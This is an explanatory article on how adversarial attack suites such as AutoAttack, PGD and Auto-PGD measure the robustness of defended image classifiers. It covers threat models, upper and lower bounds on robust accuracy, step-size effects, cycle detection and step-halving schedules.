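# How reliable are adversarial attack suites for evaluating defended neural networks?

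## What an attack can show about a defended model

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers attack their own models to learn how the models behave on the worst input an opponent could supply. Because different attacks succeed on different images, evaluators often run several as an attack suite and count the classifier as failing on an image if any attack in the suite succeeds. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack remains, as of September 2026, the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust classifiers.

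### The classifier and its attacker

A classifier f takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. If the correct label is y, an adversarial example is an altered image x + δ for which f no longer predicts y, where the change δ belongs to a set Δ of permitted changes.

Without Δ the definition would be empty, because an attacker could always change the label by painting a dog over a cat, and the new label would be correct. The threat model is the statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The paper's guiding principle on knowledge is to assume that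 the attacker knows the inner workings of the defence completely. A white-box attack uses this access to compute the model's gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs.

A single number, the perturbation budget ε, usually defines the attacker's capability. Under the most common rule, the l∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the standard scale from 0 to 255. For the larger images of ImageNet, it is 4/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) takes these thresholds from earlier literature, which set them so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label.

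Real attackers can do more than make small pixel changes. They can rotate an image, crop it or put a sticker on the object, and a model that withstands small pixel changes may fail against all of these. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but still think small changes are worth testing, because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Stating the exact limit on pixel changes also keeps the comparison fair, since breaking a defence at 16/255 does not disprove its claim of robustness at 8/255.

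### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change the threat model permits. The two can differ widely. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples to make it resist them. Its clean accuracy was 87.14%, but it labeled only 44.04% of the test images correctly after AutoAttack at 8/255. An undefended network does much worse. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a median of only three gradient steps made a standard ImageNet network misclassify an image, and notes that a little computation often reduces the robust accuracy of such models to nearly zero.

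Random testing is no substitute for this kind of search, because an attacker deliberately looks for rare failures that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing.

The term "robust accuracy" is used in two senses, which can be confusing. True robust accuracy, as defined above, is a property of the model and covers every permitted change, but nobody can try them all. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the popular usage to Madry and colleagues, for whom the term meant accuracy under one particular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the permitted region after each step. Accuracy measured this way also depends on the attack. Papers report the measured figure, usually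 beside clean accuracy, and readers can easily mistake it for the true one.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Take a test set of n images. Let V be the set of images that the model gets wrong under at least one permitted change, and let V_A be those for which attack A actually finds such a change. (An image that the model mislabels from the start belongs to both.) Anyone can check a find: confirm that the altered image lies within the budget, feed it to the complete model and read off the label. Hence every image in V_A is also in V, and it follows that

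true robust accuracy = 1 − |V|/n ≤ 1 − |V_A|/n = measured robust accuracy.

The argument holds regardless of how A works. Crude and sophisticated attacks both give valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, differing only in how close the bound is to the true value. If two attacks under the same threat model leave 50% and 44% of the images correctly classified, 44% is always the better estimate, and averaging the two gains nothing. The argument assumes that the model always gives the same answer for the same image. For a model with a random component, robust accuracy itself needs a more careful definition.

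A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, because the attacker can produce it. A failed attack is ambiguous, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) explains, because the model may be robust on that image or the attack may be too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

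Published defences have sometimes kept high accuracy under the original attacks and lost nearly all of it under stronger ones. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-examined several defences with attacks that estimate the slope of the loss from the model's outputs, without using its gradients. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for one CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to 0% for an ImageNet defence that cleaned up images before classifying them. The original attacks had missed these vulnerable images, often because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby. The paper defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true adversarial risk minus the risk that the attack measures. Nobody can compute that difference exactly, but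 the additional risk found by a stronger attack is a lower bound on it.

Measured robust accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the evaluation. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) likewise concludes from the earlier literature that the reported figure depends on the evaluation's strength and protocol.

### Bounds from below

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter the label of a given image. The share of correctly labelled images with certificates is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, describe attacks and certificates as symmetric approaches to one problem. For small networks, the exact value can sometimes be computed. *Evaluating Robustness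 of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports exact results for a network that reads handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.4, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, its robust accuracy was 51.02%. PGD had given an upper bound of 60.78%, almost ten percentage points above the exact figure, and an earlier certification method had given a lower bound of 37.51%, more than thirteen points below it.

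The exact method took about ten hours on eight processors for a network with fewer than 5,000 of the switching units that make the problem hard, and the computation soon becomes intractable as networks grow. Certificates that take less computation tend to be loose unless the builder trained the network with certification in mind. For networks trained that way, the upper bound from an attack and the certified lower bound can be close. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to reduce one digit classifier's accuracy to 93.96%, and its verified lower bound was 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Even so, a certificate covers only the images for which someone computed it. For most large defended models, the attack figure is the best available estimate, and RobustBench records only figures of this kind.

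### What "stronger" can mean

Doldo and colleagues call an attack stronger if it causes more misclassifications and so gives a tighter upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. This compares averages over a test set, and the result holds only for the model and budget tested. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest against every model, because each makes assumptions that some models may violate.

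Another useful comparison is between attacks that use the same amount of computation, since beating an attack by taking ten times as many gradient steps is little evidence of a better method. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues say that an attack could replace AutoAttack if it needed no tuning and consistently gave lower robust accuracy across many models for a similar amount of computation. This is a sensible way to choose a standard tool, but it has no bearing on whether a bound is valid. The threat model limits how far the pixels may move but seldom limits how long the attacker may compute, so an adversarial example counts equally whether it took a second or a week to find.

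In the most demanding sense, attack A is stronger than attack B if A breaks every image that B breaks and at least one more. Only then can an evaluator drop B and be sure of not missing any image that can be broken by B. The exact method for digit classifiers was stronger than PGD in this sense, because it found an adversarial example for every test image on which PGD had found one, and for others. Two ordinary attacks are unlikely to be related this way. Croce and Hein observe that different attacks may yield similar robust accuracy on the same model yet succeed on different images, which is one of their reasons for building a suite.

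### Ten images

In an invented example, a model correctly classifies all ten test images, numbered 1 to 10, before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 100%. The suite includes attacks A and B but not C and D.

| Attack | Images broken | Robust accuracy when run alone | Robust accuracy when run with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 50% | 30% |
| B | 4 to 7 | 60% | 30% |
| C | 8 | 90% | 20% |
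| D | 1 to 6 | 40% | 30% |

Together, A and B break images 1 to 7, so the model's accuracy under the suite is 30%. This is lower than its accuracy under either attack alone because each attack breaks some images that the other doesn't. Carlini and colleagues recommend calculating accuracy this way, by taking the worst result for each image across all attacks and then averaging over images. Reporting only the best single attack would give 50%, and averaging the two attacks' scores would give 55%, which is not a useful bound.

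Attack C breaks only one of the ten images, far fewer than A or B. But that image is number 8, which neither A nor B breaks, so adding C to the suite lowers the bound to 20%. Attack D breaks more images than either A or B alone, but adding it doesn't change the bound, because A and B together already break every image that D can break. No attack here breaks image 9 or 10. They may be safe, or the next attack someone tries may break both, in which case the true robust accuracy is zero.

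Because of the way a suite combines results, its score can never be higher than the score of any attack it contains, provided that the runs are the same. The suite is not guaranteed to beat an attack it does not contain, however simple that attack is.

Other evaluations sometimes find a lower robust accuracy (the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack) than AutoAttack does. On a CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues, AutoAttack found a robust accuracy of 18.50%, already far below the 52.4% they had reported. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack, the suite's black-box attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. They used 30 random starting points where AutoAttack uses one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. On a model by Qin and colleagues, the difference was tiny. AutoAttack gave 52.84%, and the original paper had reported 52.81% using a PGD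 variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which took far more computation. To account for such results, RobustBench has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure whenever another evaluation has fooled the model on more images.

### Two claims to keep apart

"PGD beats AutoAttack" can thus mean either that PGD leaves fewer images correctly classified than a single component of the suite, such as Auto-PGD, the variant that adjusts its own step size, or that PGD leaves fewer than all four components combined. An attack that beats the suite must also beat every component, but the converse is false. Attack D beats each component, yet it leaves 40% of images correctly classified, while the suite leaves 30%.

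Separate scores for PGD and Auto-PGD on the same images, with the same budget and preferably the same amount of computation, are enough to settle the claim about a component. The claim about the suite requires the suite's combined score. It also helps to know which images each attack broke, because a simple attack can score worse than the suite overall and still break an image the suite missed, as attack C does. The published robust accuracy is then too high, even though the attack has not beaten the suite.

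## Projected gradient descent with a fixed step size

PGD, the plain attack in these comparisons, repeats a one-step attack many times with the same step size. Most of its behaviour, including its odder failures, follows from how much one step can change a pixel's value.

### One signed step

An attacker needs some quantity to push upwards. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss L, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. (Other losses sometimes work better.) The gradient of L with respect to the image has one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that value raises the loss, and the size of the entry gives the rate. For small changes δ the loss is close to linear:

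L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under the l∞ limit the attacker may choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. Each term is largest at δᵢ = ε when gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε when it is negative, so only the sign of the gradient matters. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

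x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The loss then rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). An image has thousands of pixel values, so tiny changes that each raise the loss can add up to a large increase. For logistic regression, where a single weighted sum of the pixels decides the label, the method is exact, meaning that no permitted change raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

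In a deep network the linear approximation holds only near the starting image, so a jump straight to the edge of the permitted region may land where the original gradient no longer points toward higher loss. In an extreme case, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It labelled 90.3% of the clean test images correctly and 95.1% of the FGSM images, because it had learned to recognise the narrow family of changes that FGSM makes. When the images were perturbed with seven steps of PGD instead, it labelled none correctly.

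### Many steps and a projection

PGD takes a shorter step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the scheme as the "basic iterative method", and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard test under its present name. If δᵗ is the change to the image after t steps, the next one is

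δᵗ⁺¹ = clip(δᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δᵗ, y)), −ε, ε)

The step size α is the distance that each pixel value moves in one step. The projection is a clip that sets any entry of the perturbation above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε, which gives the nearest point in the permitted region. A second clip keeps the pixels within their valid range. PGD is the same as FGSM when it starts at the unaltered image and takes a single step with α = ε.

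Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples. It correctly classified 56.1% of the test images under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so twenty-step PGD needed about twenty times as much computation as FGSM to lower accuracy by about ten more points.

Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so pixels with small entries take the same size step as those with large ones. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a one-step variant that keeps the raw gradient. Raw gradients with respect to the image are small and uneven, and pixels with small entries hardly move. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on a defended CIFAR-10 model. After seven steps, 86.9% of the pixel values had reached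 the edge of the budget with signed gradients and 59.1% with raw gradients, and robust accuracy was 43.19% with signed gradients and 44.54% with raw gradients.

Yang and colleagues conclude that PGD succeeds because the sign produces large changes. Their theorem supports this only in part, since it limits how much a small change can raise the loss in one step but doesn't guarantee that a large change will raise it at all. Results from their own alternative also show that larger changes do not always make a stronger attack. This method adds up raw gradients without clipping the running total and clips only the image that it feeds to the network. It left fewer pixels at the edge than PGD did (70.6%) and still reached a lower robust accuracy, 42.88%. Over 19 combinations of model and budget, all with seven steps, it beat PGD in 17 and tied in two, by 1.15 percentage points at most. Signed steps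 are thus a good default, although slightly stronger attacks are possible. They also make α easy to choose, as Mądry and colleagues mention, because it is in the same units as ε.

### Random starts, restarts and momentum

PGD usually starts from a random point in the permitted region, with each entry of δ⁰ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. If the classifier is deterministic, every step after that draw is too. A restart is a run from another random point, and evaluators combine the runs the same way they combine the attacks in a suite. The evaluation in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for instance, used 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts.

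Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at many widely separated points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima, though they granted that isolated higher ones might exist. Yet on their defended digit classifier, 20 restarts of the 40-step attack lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. The two findings are compatible because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the label of an image that is already close to being misclassified. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack later included in AutoAttack, also notes that restarts help most attacks, especially against models trained for robustness.

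A random start can weaken an attack that takes only one step. Mądry and colleagues tried making a small random change to the image before applying FGSM. Against a normally trained wide network, this was stronger than plain FGSM, leaving 25.1% of images correctly classified rather than 32.7%. Against the PGD-trained network, it was weaker, leaving 60.3% correctly classified rather than 56.1%.

Attackers also commonly add momentum to PGD. They keep a running sum of past gradients and use the sign of that sum for each step, so a single opposing gradient does not immediately reverse the direction in which a pixel is changing. In plain PGD, each step depends only on the current point.

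### What the step size decides

In a hypothetical example, an image has two pixels and the budget is ε = 8. The permitted changes (a, b) form a square with corners at (±8, ±8). The loss always rises with a, and for any a it is highest at b = 3. The classifier errs only where a is at least 7 and b is between 1 and 5. PGD starts at (0, 0).

| Step size α | Successive changes (a, b) | Result |
|---|---|---|
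| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), … | at (5, 3) after ten steps; succeeds at step 14 |
| 2 | (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 2), (8, 4) | succeeds at step 4 |
| 8 | (8, 8), (8, 0), (8, 8), … | never succeeds |
| 16 | (8, 8), (8, −8), (8, 8), … | never succeeds |

With α = 0.5, the attack moves in the right direction, but ten steps are too few. The first step in the row for α = 8 is FGSM, and it lands in the wrong corner. Repeating that step does not help, because b jumps over the vulnerable range every time.

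The last row shows what always happens when α = 2ε. A coordinate somewhere between −ε and ε that moves up by 2ε ends at ε or beyond, and the clip puts it at exactly ε. Moving down puts it at −ε. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient therefore lands on a face of the region at every step, and if none of the gradients is zero the attack only ever visits corners. (Where a pixel is already nearly black or white, the valid pixel range cuts the move shorter.)

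Large steps are sometimes better, though. If the classifier in the example erred only near the corner (8, 8), with the same loss, the two large steps would succeed immediately. An attack with a step of 2 would reach the right-hand edge and then alternate between b = 4 and b = 2 indefinitely, because the gradient would keep leading it towards a peak in the loss where the label does not change. The best step size depends on where a model's errors lie, which an attacker can't know in advance, so Yang and colleagues searched seven values between 0.2ε and 2ε when they tuned PGD.

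Before running an attack, one can check whether its steps are large and numerous enough to reach the edge of the allowed region. In T steps of size α, a coordinate can move at most Tα, so an attack that starts at the unaltered image can reach the edge only if Tα is at least ε. From a random start, a coordinate may have to cross the whole region, a distance of 2ε. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale and, for budgets up to 16, took 1.25ε steps, so a pixel could move up to 1.25ε. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 against a budget of 0.3 on digits, and seven steps of 2 against a budget of 8 when training on CIFAR-10. Both of their settings can reach the edge from the centre, but neither can move a pixel from one edge to the opposite one.

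Many attacks succeed well before any pixel reaches the edge of the budget. Doldo and colleagues tested twelve defended models, starting from the unaltered image and taking steps of ε/4. The median successful attack took two or three steps, depending on the model. Three steps of this size move a pixel by at most three quarters of the budget, so at least half of the successes on each model came before any pixel reached the edge. The remaining steps are used on harder images, where an attack with a fixed step size can get stuck.

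### Why a fixed step runs in circles

PGD with a signed step of constant length may not converge to an optimum. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that it can fail to converge even on convex problems, the easiest kind for gradient methods. In the example, once the second pixel, b, reaches 2, it alternates between 4 and 2. It cannot stop at 3 because the step does not shrink as the slope does.

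An oscillation of this kind becomes a cycle when the whole image returns to a point it has already visited. Plain PGD has neither momentum nor a changing step size, so the current point determines the next one. If the point at step 900 equals the point at step 898, the point at step 901 will equal the point at step 899, and so on for as long as the attack runs. If the attacker has checked the label at every step, every point on the loop has already failed, so the attack can succeed only with a different start, step size or loss.

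Doldo and colleagues describe how the attack typically starts to cycle on defended models. The gradient points towards a maximum outside the permitted region, the step overshoots, and the projection returns the image to the boundary, where the next gradient sends it back the other way. They saw many cycles of two points and some longer ones, which were more common on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet. In one CIFAR-10 run, a two-point cycle began only after 845 steps. They saw no cycles in the interior of the region.

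They also measured the cosine similarity between successive signed gradients, which settled near 0.7 in one loop between two points. For vectors of +1s and −1s, the similarity equals 1 − 2p, where p is the share of entries that differ, so the gradient's sign flipped for about 15% of the pixel values at every step. The other 85% received the same update each time and yet returned to the same values, which is possible only if the projection was holding them against a face of the allowed region.

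### Stopping at the first repeat

The cycle detection algorithm of Doldo and colleagues exploits this. After each step, it checks whether the classifier now misclassifies the image, and if so it reports success. Otherwise it checks the current change to the image against a record of all earlier ones. If it finds a match, it ends the attack as a failure. If not, it adds the change to the record and continues, up to the usual maximum number of steps. To save memory, the record holds a short numerical fingerprint of each change. Two different changes could in principle share a fingerprint and stop the attack too soon, so an identical result is strictly guaranteed only when the changes themselves are compared.

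One experiment compared PGD with and without detection on 12 models from RobustBench, allowing up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 per image. Robust accuracy was identical to two decimal places on every model, but the amount of computation saved by detection varied greatly between models.

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in PGD steps, by model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 41.67%, 89.91%, 90.79%, 91.00%, 91.83% |
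| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 1.68%, 1.70%, 95.63%, 96.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 45.75%, 95.36%, 96.38% |

For one of the ImageNet models, the total fell from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million. Nearly all of the saving comes from images on which the attack never succeeds, because both versions stop as soon as they succeed. Several widely used attack libraries lack that check and would run all 1,000 steps on an image even if the attack succeeded at the third. Running time fell roughly in line with the number of steps, except on the two CIFAR-100 models where the number of steps fell by less than 2%. On those, keeping the record made the attack 0.28% and 1.94% slower.

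On both of those models, PGD ran all 1,000 steps on the median surviving image without revisiting a point, so a longer run might have broken more images. On a model where nearly every surviving image ends in a loop, a longer run from the same start would be wasted. A loop is not evidence that the image is safe, however. In the two-pixel example, PGD loops at α = 16, but a step size of 2 finds an error.

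The attack can use the saved steps for restarts. Doldo and colleagues restarted from a new random point whenever a cycle appeared, using up to 500 steps per image in total. On seven CIFAR models, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with stopping at the first cycle, and on two it made no improvement. In the same tests, plain PGD often matched or beat Auto-PGD.

### When one step beat ten

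An iterated attack should normally beat FGSM, and when it doesn't, the step size is the first thing to check. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) reports such a case outside image classification, in small neural networks that detect phishing links and malicious network traffic from tables of 48 and 43 features, respectively. The paper rescales every feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, and tests budgets from 0 to 0.30. Its Robustness Index is the average accuracy over that range, so a lower value means a stronger attack. FGSM was stronger than PGD with ten steps of 0.01 on both tasks, scoring 0.610 against PGD's 0.725 on phishing links and 0.692 against 0.733 on network traffic.

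They then varied the step size and kept the number of steps at ten. Multiplying the two gives the furthest that any feature could move, which accounts for the order of the results on network traffic:

| Attack | Furthest move at a budget of 0.30 | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |
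| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

PGD was weaker than FGSM at every setting that could not use the full budget and stronger at both settings that could. Rajhans and Khawarev report the same reversal at 0.05 on the phishing data. The absolute values need some caution because the traffic classifier's accuracy under the weakest attack, 0.776, is slightly above the 0.774 they give elsewhere for its accuracy with no attack. The ordering within the comparison is still consistent with the arithmetic.

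Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, not 0.30 as they assume in their explanation. From this error they conclude that PGD recovers its strength at the largest budget and falls short at small ones, where they say clipping keeps it away from the boundary. But at a budget of 0.033, the attack reaches the boundary in four steps and clipping keeps it there. At 0.30, it can move only a third of the allowed distance. If it starts from the unaltered input, it produces exactly the same examples at 0.30 as at 0.10, because clipping has no effect at any budget in that range.

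Ten steps of 0.01 would fall equally short on images with a budget of 0.30, so the problem is not limited to rescaled tables, as they suggest it is. They recommend setting α to ε divided by the number of steps, which is a clear improvement on a fixed 0.01, but a feature then reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. A single reversal in ten steps leaves it at 0.8ε.

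## Auto-PGD: halving the step and returning to the best point

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that shortens its step as it runs. Croce and Hein designed it to remove three faults they saw in PGD. First, the fixed step size can keep the attack from converging and makes its result depend heavily on the value the evaluator picked. Second, PGD does not adapt to the number of iterations available, so its first 20 steps are the same whether it runs for 20 iterations or 1,000. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results. They therefore warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of iterations. Third, PGD uses the same step size whether the loss is climbing steadily or has been cycling for hundreds of iterations.

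APGD keeps PGD's signed gradient and projection. It adds momentum, a list of checkpoints at which it may halve the step, and a record of the point with the highest loss so far. After choosing a loss, the evaluator only has to choose the number of iterations.

### One update

Each iteration begins with an ordinary PGD step, projection included, from the current change δᵗ with the current step size αₜ. PGD would move to the resulting point, u. APGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move:

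δᵗ⁺¹ = clip(δᵗ + 0.75(u − δᵗ) + 0.25(δᵗ − δᵗ⁻¹), −ε, ε)

As before, a further clip keeps the pixels within their valid range. The first iteration has no previous move, so it goes all the way to u. After that, where clipping has no effect, a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign continues to move by the full αₜ, since 0.75αₜ + 0.25αₜ = αₜ. If the gradient reverses, the pixel moves back by only 0.75αₜ − 0.25αₜ = 0.5αₜ.

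APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted region. Plain PGD with that step only visits corners, so in the two-pixel example of the previous section it never reached the vulnerable strip, where a is at least 7 and b lies between 1 and 5. APGD also jumps first from (0, 0) to (8, 8). There the gradient for b turns negative and u is (8, −8), so b becomes 8 − 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 8 = −2. The gradient then turns positive, u returns to (8, 8), and b becomes −2 + 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 3. The attack succeeds on its third step, before APGD has halved the step size. Landing exactly on the peak was luck, but momentum makes it possible to stop between the edges.

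Croce and Hein give the large early steps as their reason for keeping some of the previous move.

### The checkpoints

APGD may change its step size only at certain iterations, which it works out in advance as fractions of the budget. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6%:

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

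Each checkpoint is one of the fractions multiplied by the number of iterations, rounded up. With 100 iterations, the intervals between checkpoints are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6. The third column below shows the step size if APGD halves it at every checkpoint. The last column shows how many steps in the interval must raise the loss to avoid a halving under Condition 1, which the next part explains.

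| Checkpoint | Interval before it | Step size in that interval, at the smallest | Rises needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 2ε | 17 |
| 41 | 19 | ε | 15 |
| 57 | 16 | ε/2 | 12 |
| 70 | 13 | ε/4 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | ε/8 | 8 |
| 87 | 7 | ε/16 | 6 |
| 93 | 6 | ε/32 | 5 |
| 99 | 6 | ε/64 | 5 |

After eight halvings the step size is 2ε/256, or ε/128. In the published pseudocode, the attack never takes a step that small, because the last halving comes after it has used its hundredth gradient. Its shortest step is ε/64, which is an eighth of one level on the 0–255 scale for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255.

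Because the checkpoints are set as fractions of the iteration budget, a larger budget lengthens every phase. A run of 1,000 iterations keeps its step at 2ε for at least the first 220, so an evaluator who plans 1,000 iterations and stops at 100 never reaches a shorter step. Even from the same start, a longer APGD run may miss an image that a shorter run broke, because the two can take different paths from the shorter run's first checkpoint onwards. With plain PGD, a longer run from the same start begins with the same updates, so it breaks every image that the shorter run broke, provided the label is checked at every step.

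### Two conditions for halving

At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds.

Condition 1 holds if the loss rose, compared with the previous step, in less than a fraction ρ of the steps since the last checkpoint. Croce and Hein set ρ to 0.75. The size of the rises doesn't matter, so a run that alternates between large gains and small losses leads to a halving, even though 22 tiny gains in a row would leave the step unchanged.

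Condition 2 holds if APGD left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its highest loss since then. It is meant to stop the attack from getting caught in cycles. A cycle of two points, which Doldo and colleagues often saw in plain PGD, raises the loss on at most every second step, so Condition 1 is enough to catch it. But a cycle of five points could raise the loss on four steps out of five and then drop back, satisfying the 75% rule indefinitely without ever reaching a new highest loss.

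Whenever APGD halves the step, it also returns to the best point it has found, so unlike a random restart, it keeps the progress it has made. A shorter step makes the search more local, and Croce and Hein reason that a more local search should take place around the best point so far.

A hypothetical 20-iteration run illustrates both conditions. Its first three checkpoints are at iterations 5, 9 and 12, and its initial loss is 0.40.

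| Iterations | Loss after each | Rises | Best loss so far | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.55, 0.70, 0.62, 0.80, 0.95 | 4 of 5 | 0.95 | neither condition holds; the step stays at 2ε |
| 6–9 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.72, 0.85 | 3 of 4 | 0.95 | Condition 2 holds; the step falls to ε |
| 10–12 | 0.95, 1.10, 1.02 | 2 of 3 | 1.10 | Condition 1 holds; the step falls to ε/2 |

At iteration 9, exactly 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint have raised the loss, so Condition 1 does not hold. But over those four iterations the loss fell and then rose without passing 0.95, and the attack did not change the step size at iteration 5, so Condition 2 holds. The attack returns to the point from iteration 5, which is why the loss at iteration 10 is 0.95 again. (The formula counts this return as a rise, because 0.95 is more than 0.85.) At iteration 12, the best loss has just improved to 1.10,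 but APGD still halves the step because only two of the three steps count as rises, which is less than 75%. The search resumes from the point at iteration 11.

When APGD returns to the best point, the pseudocode replaces the current point but leaves the previous point unchanged. In the next update, the "previous move" is therefore the jump from that previous point to the best point, and APGD continues a quarter of that jump past the best point.

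### Broad search first, local search later

Croce and Hein describe the schedule as a gradual shift from exploration to exploitation. Long steps let the attack sample distant parts of the permitted region, and short ones let it increase the loss locally. They wanted a fairly long exploration phase because random restarts help PGD, which suggests to them that searching the whole region is useful. The later checkpoints are closer together because short steps tend to raise the loss more often but by less.

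In the first 22 iterations, a single step can take a pixel across the whole region (see the first table). If APGD halves the step at every checkpoint, the steps after the 80th iteration add up to only about 0.72ε. That is not enough to bring a pixel from the edge back to its original value, so by then the attack is largely confined to one neighbourhood.

Auto-PGD follows the loss, and if the loss keeps rising during a run, it may barely shorten its step. A schedule fixed in advance would shorten the step regardless. The adaptive rule is an advantage only when the loss is a good guide to where the classifier goes wrong.

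### The comparison on the Madry and TRADES models

Croce and Hein first tested the schedule in 2020, on four defended classifiers. Two came from Mądry and colleagues, and two were trained with TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019 for balancing clean accuracy against robustness. Each pair had one model for CIFAR-10 and one for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. To isolate the effect of the step size, Croce and Hein compared APGD with a version of PGD that had the same momentum. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with each of seven fixed steps: 2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100. They ran APGD with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. All the attacks maximised cross-entropy on 1,000 test images.

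APGD reached the highest average loss on all four models, whatever its budget. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, as expected from a longer exploration phase. Momentum PGD levelled off at a lower loss with every step size. The paper's text says that APGD always gave the lowest robust accuracy, but the caption to the graphs says "almost always", which is the safer claim to rely on.

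The same paper gives exact figures for these four models from a separate run on the full test sets, with 100 iterations and five random starts per attack. Each kind of PGD ran with three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), and the table shows the best of the three results.

| Model | Plain PGD, best step | Momentum PGD, best step | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 44.81% | 44.56% |
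| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.24% | 55.21% | 55.08% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.29% | 89.40% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 94.07% | 93.80% | 93.14% |

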